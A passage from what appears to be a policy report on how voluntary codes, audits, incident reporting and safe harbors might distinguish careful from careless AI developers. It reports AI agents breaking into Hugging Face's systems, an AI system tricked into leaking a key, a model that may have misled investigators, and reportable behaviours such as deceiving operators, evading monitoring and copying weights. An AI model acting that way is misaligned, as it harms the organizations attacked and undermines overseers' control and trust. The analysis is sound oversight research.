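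Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes much of the administration's policy, cites the government's actions after the June order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a wider launch in July.

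If companies expect this treatment, careful and careless ones will both submit their models, a pooling outcome, though the government could still learn a good deal from the tests. Participation is even harder to interpret because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. Another company may cooperate to stay on good terms with the president rather than because it is confident in its safety work.

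Some members of Congress want to drop the voluntary approach. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

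### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes the four safeguards they promised:

- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
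- An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

The Accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open that its measures could become law over time. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, but also that the Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely claimed to have an external auditor could plausibly face a deception case. This gives the promise some legal weight, but only if someone discovers that the claim is false.

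The commitments may also affect lawsuits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually change what courts and others expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. Refusing to sign may therefore give a company little legal protection, and signing helps its reputation.

A careless company could join with little expense or effort. Many developers already have internal safety teams, and a board can set up a committee without giving it the power to stop anything. The external auditor is the safeguard most likely to expose a careless company, but the companies have no common auditor and no agreed way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor. California, by contrast, is creating a process for approving AI auditors. *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article by Desai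 (2026), discusses who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem is real. Plants in Mexico's Clean Industry program also paid their own auditors, but had to choose them from the regulator's list.

The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the Accord stricter but could also cause legal trouble. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow down AI development. Antitrust law also limited what the chemical industry's association could do to members that ignored Responsible Care.

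### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

The closest precedent for the Accord is a set of eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company got a point for each question on which documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept its promise.

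The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, had the lowest, 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.)

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A company with a large communications department could also score well without being careful. The scoring involved a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if they had guessed. They resolved their disagreements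 by discussion.

Some promises were so easy to keep that they didn't distinguish the companies from one another. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government consortium. Fourteen had perfect scores on labeling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because their models didn't produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

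The companies differed on the more demanding promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for every type of risk on the White House's list. This is some evidence that commitments are more informative when they require a company to give outsiders access to its models.

Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They didn't measure what the companies were doing before signing or compare them with companies that never signed, so no one can tell from the scores whether the commitments changed anything. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether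 they would have done it anyway.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord in one respect, by pledging to admit embedded outside evaluators, who would work inside the company. These evaluators could see how managers respond when a test goes badly shortly before a launch, which no published document would show. A well-placed evaluator might catch far more than the 26 percent of fakers needed in the worked example.

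Evaluators will deter careless companies only if they can report problems to someone with the power to act. A careless company could let evaluators in at little risk if it chooses and pays them, approves what they publish and can dismiss them. Working inside a company can also make evaluators lenient, as it did the FAA's principal inspector at Southwest. Until evaluators are at work on known terms, the pledges are evidence only of what the companies are willing to promise.

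In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and six other companies made a similar but looser promise abroad, backing the "Paris call for AI safety and security" along with six governments. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta haven't signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

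### Two ways to read a refusal

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole EU code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Many of the 21 are small developers to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply. The table shows what eight large companies have done.

| Company | EU code | Federal testing agreement by May 2026 | White House Accord | Score on 2023 commitments |
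| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | 83% |
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | 80% |
| Google | Signed | Yes | Signed | 77% |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Did not sign | 73% |
| Amazon | Signed | None reported | Did not sign | 67% |
| Meta | Refused | None reported | Signed | 67% |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | None reported | Signed | 50% |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | Signed | Not scored |

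Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He shared some European businesses' worry that the rules would hold back AI development in Europe.

A skeptic would point out that Meta signed the Accord, which nobody can enforce, but not the code, which is backed by fines. If it objected mainly to the rules on copyright or transparency, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Vague legal duties may also suit a careless company with good lawyers better than a code that lists specific measures.

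But after refusing to sign, Meta still has the same legal duties and faces the same fines, and it has accepted extra paperwork and probably more questions from the AI Office. A company with something to hide would normally want to avoid that attention. A careful company might refuse if its lawyers thought that signing would commit it to more than the law requires. Meta's score on the 2023 commitments, which was the same as Amazon's, doesn't show whether its refusal was careful or careless.

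A refusal reveals little about whether a developer is careless when honest objections are common. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are careless, and that 30 percent of both types refuse to join because of a legal objection. Among the remaining careless developers, one in five refuses because it doesn't want to meet the safety standards. Then 30 percent of careful developers and 44 percent of careless ones refuse, so a developer that refuses has a 59 percent chance of being careless, up from 50 percent before it refused.

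xAI's partial signature is even harder to read as carelessness about safety, since it accepted the safety chapter and turned down the other two. And Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, without giving their reasons. Both companies had already signed the stricter EU code, so their absence from the Accord is weak evidence against them.

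The AI Office can learn more from what a company does after refusing to sign the code than from the refusal itself. If Meta refused for legal reasons, it should be able to show in its gap analysis that its own measures protect people as well as the code's would. A careless company would find this much harder to show, provided the AI Office tests the measures instead of only reading about them.

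## Legal credit for audited AI: California's SB 813

The voluntary programs in Europe and Washington offer AI developers simpler paperwork or the government's goodwill. In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a reward with a clearer cash value. Under his bill, SB 813, a developer that a private body had certified would find it easier to defend itself in court if its model hurt someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, according to CIO Dive, but by then legislators had rewritten it several times and reduced the reward. The table shows the main versions in order, based on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

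| Version | Who would check developers | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private bodies approved by a state commission | A certificate, with no legal protection |
| July 2026 | Auditors applying state standards | A way to show "advanced safety", and some weight in court |
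| Signed September 2026 | Auditors, some of them approved by a state agency | Some weight in court |

### A shield for certified developers

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May 2025 version of the bill as a shield against liability. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that its developer had exercised reasonable care. The plaintiff could rebut this presumption with evidence.

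Legal protection like this is worth most to developers that expect to need it. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages and a careless one $60 million. If the presumption protects the careful developer in 90 percent of its cases and the careless one in only 30 percent, it saves the careful developer $9 million a year and the careless one $18 million, twice as much. For the careful developer to gain more, the presumption would have to fail in over 85 percent of the careless developer's cases.

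The presumption might have changed less than it seems, because people who sue for negligence already have to prove that the defendant was careless. It would probably have affected settlements most, since plaintiffs might accept less from a certified developer. Careless developers with certification would have benefited too, because most of the evidence against them is in their own files and might not come out before a settlement.

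The bill did give the private certifiers a reason to be strict, because the attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But even a careful certifier could certify a model that went on to cause such harm. If it certified 40 developers and each had a 1 percent chance of causing significant harm in a year, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them did. The attorney general would have had to determine whether the harm was due to lax checking or bad luck.

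### A label for going beyond the law

By January 2026 the bill no longer included the legal shield. A state commission would now approve *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), which would certify models. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, argued that IVOs, unlike fixed regulations, could keep adjusting their standards as the technology changed. As quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), it pointed to standards in accounting, cybersecurity and green building as proof that industry-led, state-enabled rules encourage both innovation and accountability. The comparison with green building is weak because insulation stays in place after an inspection, while a developer can change its model or cut its monitoring staff a week after the review.

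TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, because a careful developer would have paid for a certificate whose only definite benefit was to its reputation. The Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, also opposed the scheme.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two standards in the version of the bill that the Assembly heard on July 1. A "minimum compliance standard" would test whether a model met state law. An "advanced safety standard" would test whether it substantially exceeded the minimum, followed the latest best practices and had "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. IVOs would specialize in the advanced standard. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, said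 this would give developers that exceed the minimum a credible way to show it.

In principle, this reward suits screening much better than the shield because, like faster customs clearance, it is worth about as much to a careful firm as to a careless one. Suppose customers and insurers value the advanced label enough that it is worth $5 million a year to any developer, and meeting the standard costs the careful developer $2 million and the careless one $30 million. Then only the careful developer will try to meet it. But if a careless developer could get the label by spending $1 million on documents, it would gain $4 million, more than the careful one. So the label's usefulness for screening depends on whether the IVOs could distinguish developers that met the standard from those that only produced the documents, and on how demanding "substantially exceeds" turned out to be. EPA left "superior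 environmental performance" just as vague in Project XL, and the negotiations with 3M broke down over it.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, doubted that a commission of seven people could set standards for AI in fields as different as healthcare, finance and transportation. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulations made without the usual public comment and judicial review. TechNet warned that developers would face conflicting ideas of best practice, because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes.

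The committee's amendments added the sentence on lawsuits that remains in the signed law. But they gave an audit the same weight in court whichever standard the auditor applied, so a developer that did the minimum would have received the same legal credit as one that went well beyond it.

### What the governor signed

On August 24, legislators removed the commission and both standards. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves audits voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This credit is small, because a court would probably have let a jury hear about an audit anyway.

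This clause rewards a developer for being audited, even if the audit goes badly. The injured person's lawyers would presumably ask to see the auditor's report, and a report listing problems the developer had ignored could seriously harm the developer. So if the auditor is good, an audit is riskier for a careless developer than for a careful one.

In the earlier example, suppose a clean report cuts a developer's expected damages by a quarter, and a bad report that the developer ignores raises them by a quarter. The careful developer gets a clean report and saves $2.5 million a year, before paying the auditor. The careless developer pays $45 million instead of $60 million if the auditor misses its problems, and $75 million if the auditor finds them. If the auditor finds them 70 percent of the time, the careless developer expects to pay $66 million, so it does better without an audit. If the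 auditor finds them 20 percent of the time, it expects to pay $51 million and saves more than the careful developer. It breaks even if the auditor finds them half the time.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the bill after the August amendments. BSA predicted in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that the clause would push companies to buy audits defensively, in case a court held the lack of one against them. It wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. The signed law doesn't include that protection, only a provision that failing to comply with a standard doesn't create liability on its own.

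BSA's members would rather avoid audits, but its prediction is plausible. If it is right, careful and careless developers will all buy audits (a pooling outcome), and only the auditors' findings will tell them apart. BSA also complained that nobody had explained how a standard becomes "identified". The signed law directs the state to identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, and to consult working groups of AI engineers and safety experts, but it gives no formal procedure. Developers may not know which audits count until a court decides.

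### Who may audit, and who pays

California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for approving IVOs. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. BSA pointed out that the law doesn't require applicants to have experience with similar work or outside validation of their methods. The agency could add these requirements.

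An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but it may not accept terms that make payment, or the amount, depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of corruption but not ordinary commercial pressure. An auditor that expects to keep a $1 million-a-year contract for ten years has $10 million in revenue at stake, and the developer can replace it after one harsh report without breaking any rule. Plants in Mexico's Clean Industry program could also choose their auditors, but they at least needed a pass to get a certificate. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would weaken the commercial pressure. The state could also assign auditors to developers. SB 813 includes neither measure.

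In its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, the agency must consider

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- false statements in its application, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest;
- poor records;
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The list no longer includes significant harm from a model the organization approved, so an IVO risks less by being lenient than a certifier would have under the 2025 version.

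Auditors need good cybersecurity because they may hold developers' secrets. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, disclosed in August that an attacker had tricked one of METR's AI systems into revealing a key to a model developer's service. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing on publicly available models. METR missed this partly because its own tests use so much computing that strange errors seemed normal. Even specialists can make this mistake, so the agency will need a sensible way to judge such lapses, or it may frighten good evaluators into hiding them.

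A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more generally. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public registry. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work or auditing a company in which they have a financial interest. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

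One weakness of SB 813 is that auditors can seek a job with a company as soon as they finish auditing it. An earlier version barred them from taking such a job for 12 months, but the final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. After the Southwest case, the FAA agreed to a cooling-off period for former inspectors to prevent this kind of move.

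The auditor must describe any problems in its report, suggest fixes where appropriate and disclose gaps in the evidence. But the report goes to the company, and neither law requires anyone to send it to the state or publish it. IVOs' annual reports to the state cover their methods and funding, not their findings. A developer could therefore keep a bad report private and try another auditor, at least until a lawsuit forced it to hand the report over.

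### What an investigation takes

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigation took six days instead of the planned two and covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. Someone reading one message a minute, 40 hours a week, would have needed 29 weeks.

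The investigators therefore had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them or misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied both the money and the model. It may have done nothing wrong, but a careless company could use the same arrangement to limit what investigators find.

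The cost is not the main obstacle for large developers, since $400,000 is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. It is a much larger sum for a research organization, which is why evaluators accept free computing from the companies they study. A developer had also donated the computing that METR's attacker used. SB 813 allows payment at market rates but doesn't mention free computing, so the agency will have to decide whether such gifts compromise an IVO's independence.

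The state won't pay for investigations either. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would have paid for enrolling auditors and receiving complaints about them, but not for auditing any models.

Auditors may find access harder to get than money. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Auditors in California have no right to do either. AB 1405 defines an audit as a review of "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. A careless developer can prepare for such a review much more easily than for the kind of investigation METR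 proposes. Responsible Care's auditors also certified management systems, and researchers found no detectable effect on members' emissions or accidents.

### Compulsory audits

California's legislators have considered compulsory audits several times. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators dropped the requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued in 2025 that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules. SB 813 and AB 1405 address this by establishing auditors before requiring audits. BSA then objected that the state shouldn't approve auditors until it had decided which uses of AI needed audits. Each objection is reasonable, but if legislators accepted both, they could neither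 require audits first nor approve auditors first.

Illinois chose to require audits in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. By July, Governor Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, and state officials can see their reports. Developers must publish a summary of the findings.

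A careless developer can't avoid this audit by staying out of a program, but it can choose its auditor, and it writes the plan it must follow. If the plan promises very little, the developer may be able to comply without being careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, perhaps because they expect to pass, or because, as in Denicolò's model, firms with low compliance costs gain when rivals face the same rule.

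The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would go further. A federal center would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year. The IVO would judge whether the developer's plan was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted documents and access to its staff. The center would receive the results and could refer a case to the attorney general. Developers would still choose among the licensed IVOs, but an IVO that hid a problem could lose its license.

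Compulsory audits elsewhere could make a voluntary audit in California less informative about how careful a developer is. SB 813 directs the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable, so a developer that had to have an audit in Illinois might be able to use it to earn credit in a Californian court. Having an audit would then show only that the developer was large enough to be required to have one.

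## Whether a safe harbor for hazard evidence would screen AI developers

Under SB 813, an auditor reports to the developer, which can keep bad news private. A safe harbor for hazard evidence would reward a developer for sharing bad news with a promise from regulators, courts or both not to use it against the developer. How much a safe harbor could add depends on what developers must already report.

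### What developers already have to report

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but these summaries can leave out individual test results, including ones that alarmed engineers.

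At the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but they use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems has clearly met that definition. California officials took the same view of the July attack on Hugging Face, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI.

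The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property, so it arguably leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the attack anyway, but the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

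No US federal law clearly requires developers to report. In October 2026 the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defense official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). But the task force has no regulatory powers.

A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026 would go much further. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), developers that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or break into other systems. They would also have to report stolen weights and capabilities that could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. These duties would apply even if nobody had been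 hurt and the model wasn't on sale. The penalty could reach $2 million for each day of delay, so a developer that waited 30 days would be 23 days late and could owe up to $46 million.

Even this bill has gaps. It covers a near miss only if luck prevented the harm, so a developer whose safeguards stopped a dangerous agent wouldn't have to report it, even though other developers might lack those safeguards. It exempts bad behavior that testers provoked on purpose, if the model isn't in public use and the behavior doesn't indicate what it would do there. The duty to report begins only when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something has happened, so a developer that runs few tests and keeps few logs has little to report.

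The bill has stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Two rival proposals would also require reports of safety incidents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes one, the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors want federal rules to replace state laws on the most advanced models. The other is a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, which would require reports of major incidents to the Commerce Department and override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

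A voluntary scheme could therefore collect a lot of information that present laws don't, especially about near misses, dangerous test results and hazards in unreleased models. Near misses may be the most useful. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* said that breaches get news coverage, but nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails.

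### Protecting outside researchers

Much of the debate about AI safe harbors concerns outside researchers, who want protection from developers. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions may be breaking the company's terms of use or an anti-hacking law. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers legal language that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. HackerOne, which helps businesses find security flaws through outside hackers, has a similar scheme. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, a developer that joins promises not to take legal action against such researchers and to support them if someone else does, and it can advertise this with a banner on its profile.

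Adopting these protections might be a sign that a developer is careful, because inviting outsiders to look for flaws is riskier for a careless one. But a developer can adopt them and then ignore what researchers send. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to submit a flaw. Researchers also can't test models that nobody outside the company can use, so their findings can't replace the developer's own evidence. Outside testing does give the developer a reason to share that evidence, since a firm is more likely to report a problem that others might find.

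### Protection from whom

The idea of sharing hazard evidence predates the 2026 incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt and co-authors, proposed that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. The proposal aimed to help developers manage risks better and policymakers write better-targeted rules, and neither aim requires identifying which developers are careful.

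The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies hold back for fear of penalties from regulators, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so it has an interest in strong protection, but experience in aviation supports its argument.

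Moran's bill would limit how both regulators and plaintiffs could use a report. Nobody could use it as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalize that developer. The bill makes exceptions for preventing a risk to public safety and for enforcing the reporting duty. It would also exempt reports from public records laws. But the Commerce Department would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, so a careful developer might still worry about leaks.

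The ban on using reports to regulate is unusually broad. A careless developer could report a hazard partly to stop an agency from using that information in a case against it. The agency would have to find independent evidence, and most evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company.

Antitrust law matters when developers share evidence with each other, because they are competitors. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum designed the agreement to comply with antitrust law, and a company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards. The forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but doesn't say how many or what they were.

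The forum wants to keep this sharing separate from compulsory reporting. Companies will tell their peers less about problems if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. The forum also thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandatory rules would overwhelm regulators with minor reports. GovAI instead recommends that compulsory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, with pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on the regulator's capacity to analyze the reports. A regulator with five technical staff could be unable to keep up with near misses, but one with fifty might find patterns in them that no company could see.

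A more recent proposal offers no legal protection. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) set out a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a neutral body that would collect incidents and near misses in confidence and recommend fixes. Contributors to the draft included Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE an initial report within four business days, publish a preliminary one within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90. The alliance behind the plan, which has more than 120 members, is counting on cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat information to get companies to report. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies find it easy to support a scheme when they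 don't yet have embarrassing incidents to report.

Nvidia also described SAFE as modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. But the FAA rewards a pilot's report by waiving penalties, which SAFE can't do. NASA can also hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, whereas an anonymous report about 1,200 agents attacking another company's servers could come from only a few developers.

The White House may offer companies more protection. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, reports that in November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for the next 12 months, because existing standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. The article draws on a Bloomberg story that relied on an unnamed official. A month earlier,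 the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they didn't report incidents. It's unclear whether a company that reports an incident now would still be protected after 12 months, and careful firms tend to be the first to lose interest when a regulator's promise looks unreliable.

| Scheme | Who receives the evidence | Protection for the developer | Protects the conduct too? |
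| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Commerce Department | No use of the report in court or to regulate the developer | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Other members | Limits on how members use the evidence | No |
| SAFE (draft) | Neutral exchange and affected organizations | Confidentiality | No |
| White House task force's recommendation | Federal agencies | Limits on liability for 12 months, possibly longer | Apparently |

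### The report or the conduct

Moran's bill protects the report but not the conduct it describes. If someone can prove from other evidence that a developer let an agent break into a hospital's computers, the developer is still liable. That liability is fair to the hospital, but the bill's protection may not be enough to make the developer report.

Suppose the break-in would cost the developer $20 million in damages and fines if anyone proved it, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will prove it without the developer's report. Staying silent then costs the developer $4 million on average. If the developer reports and the hospital then hears about the break-in, the hospital can check its own logs, and the chance of independent proof might rise to 60 percent. Reporting then costs $12 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. If the harbor also waives fines, and fines are half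 of the $20 million, reporting costs $6 million, still more than staying silent.

The bill's penalty for not reporting changes the result. If a break-in comes to light a month later, the developer could also owe $46 million for reporting late. The expected cost of silence is then 0.20 × (20 + 46) = $13.2 million, which is more than reporting costs, even if only the report itself is protected. But the penalty works only when the break-in is likely enough to be traced. If that chance falls to 10 percent, the expected cost of silence is $6.6 million, and the developer keeps quiet again.

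A near miss causes no loss, so there is little to sue over. The developer mostly fears that a regulator or future plaintiff will use its report as proof that it knew about a danger. Barring that use removes most of the fear, so there is little reason to protect the conduct as well. A voluntary scheme for near misses could therefore offer generous protection for reports without excusing any harm.

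A safe harbor also needs exclusions. The FAA excludes deliberate violations, and an AI safe harbor should probably exclude a developer that lets a dangerous agent keep running after noticing the problem, as Southwest kept flying its uninspected aircraft. A developer should also lose protection if it doesn't promptly warn the organizations affected. Intent is harder to judge when an agent acts by itself. SAFE's draft avoids this difficulty for reporting, because a developer must report an incident even if the agent, or the people running it, believed the environment was a simulation. Intent still matters for deciding who deserves protection, but a company that repeatedly connects its test environments to the internet by mistake is careless even without intent.

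### The case that it would sort developers

A developer can't always keep an incident secret. An agent that breaks into another system leaves traces on computers the developer doesn't control, and victims, journalists or outside testers may find them. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in potentially harmful activity against real people and organizations during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. When outsiders discover such an incident, a developer that has already reported it looks honest, while one that hasn't loses the harbor's protection and some of the regulator's trust.

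Reporting also requires a developer to notice its own problems. A careful developer reads its agents' logs, so it can describe what went wrong and how it fixed the problem. A careless developer may not know about most of its near misses and would have to build a monitoring system to find them. Detailed reports could therefore work like education in Spence's model, because the firms that regulators want to identify can produce them with less effort.

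A developer that reports no near misses may then look suspicious. If a developer running agents on a large scale averages six near misses a year, and they happen independently, the chance of a year without any is only 0.25 percent. Such a developer that reports none is almost certainly missing them or not disclosing them. Regulators couldn't have drawn this conclusion from a solvent plant's lack of fires, because fires are rare even at careless plants.

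Trust may grow as companies use the harbor. A developer that reports a minor near miss and sees the agency keep its promise will be more willing to report a serious one. The agency also learns whose reports are complete and whose fixes work. But either side can quickly lose the other's trust. Developers will have noticed that OpenAI's report to the AI Office led to an investigation. But if the AI Office had accepted a thin report, developers would have learned that thin reports are enough.

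### The case that it would not

The most serious objection is that developers will mainly report incidents that would have become public anyway. A break-in at a well-known company is likely to become public, so careful and careless developers both have reason to report it. If an agent tries to copy its own weights inside the lab, outsiders will probably never find out, so the developer's only reasons to report it are conscience and the harbor's protection. If most reports are of the first kind, the regulator will learn little from them about which developers are careful, much as EPA learned little about GTE from its unregistered batteries.

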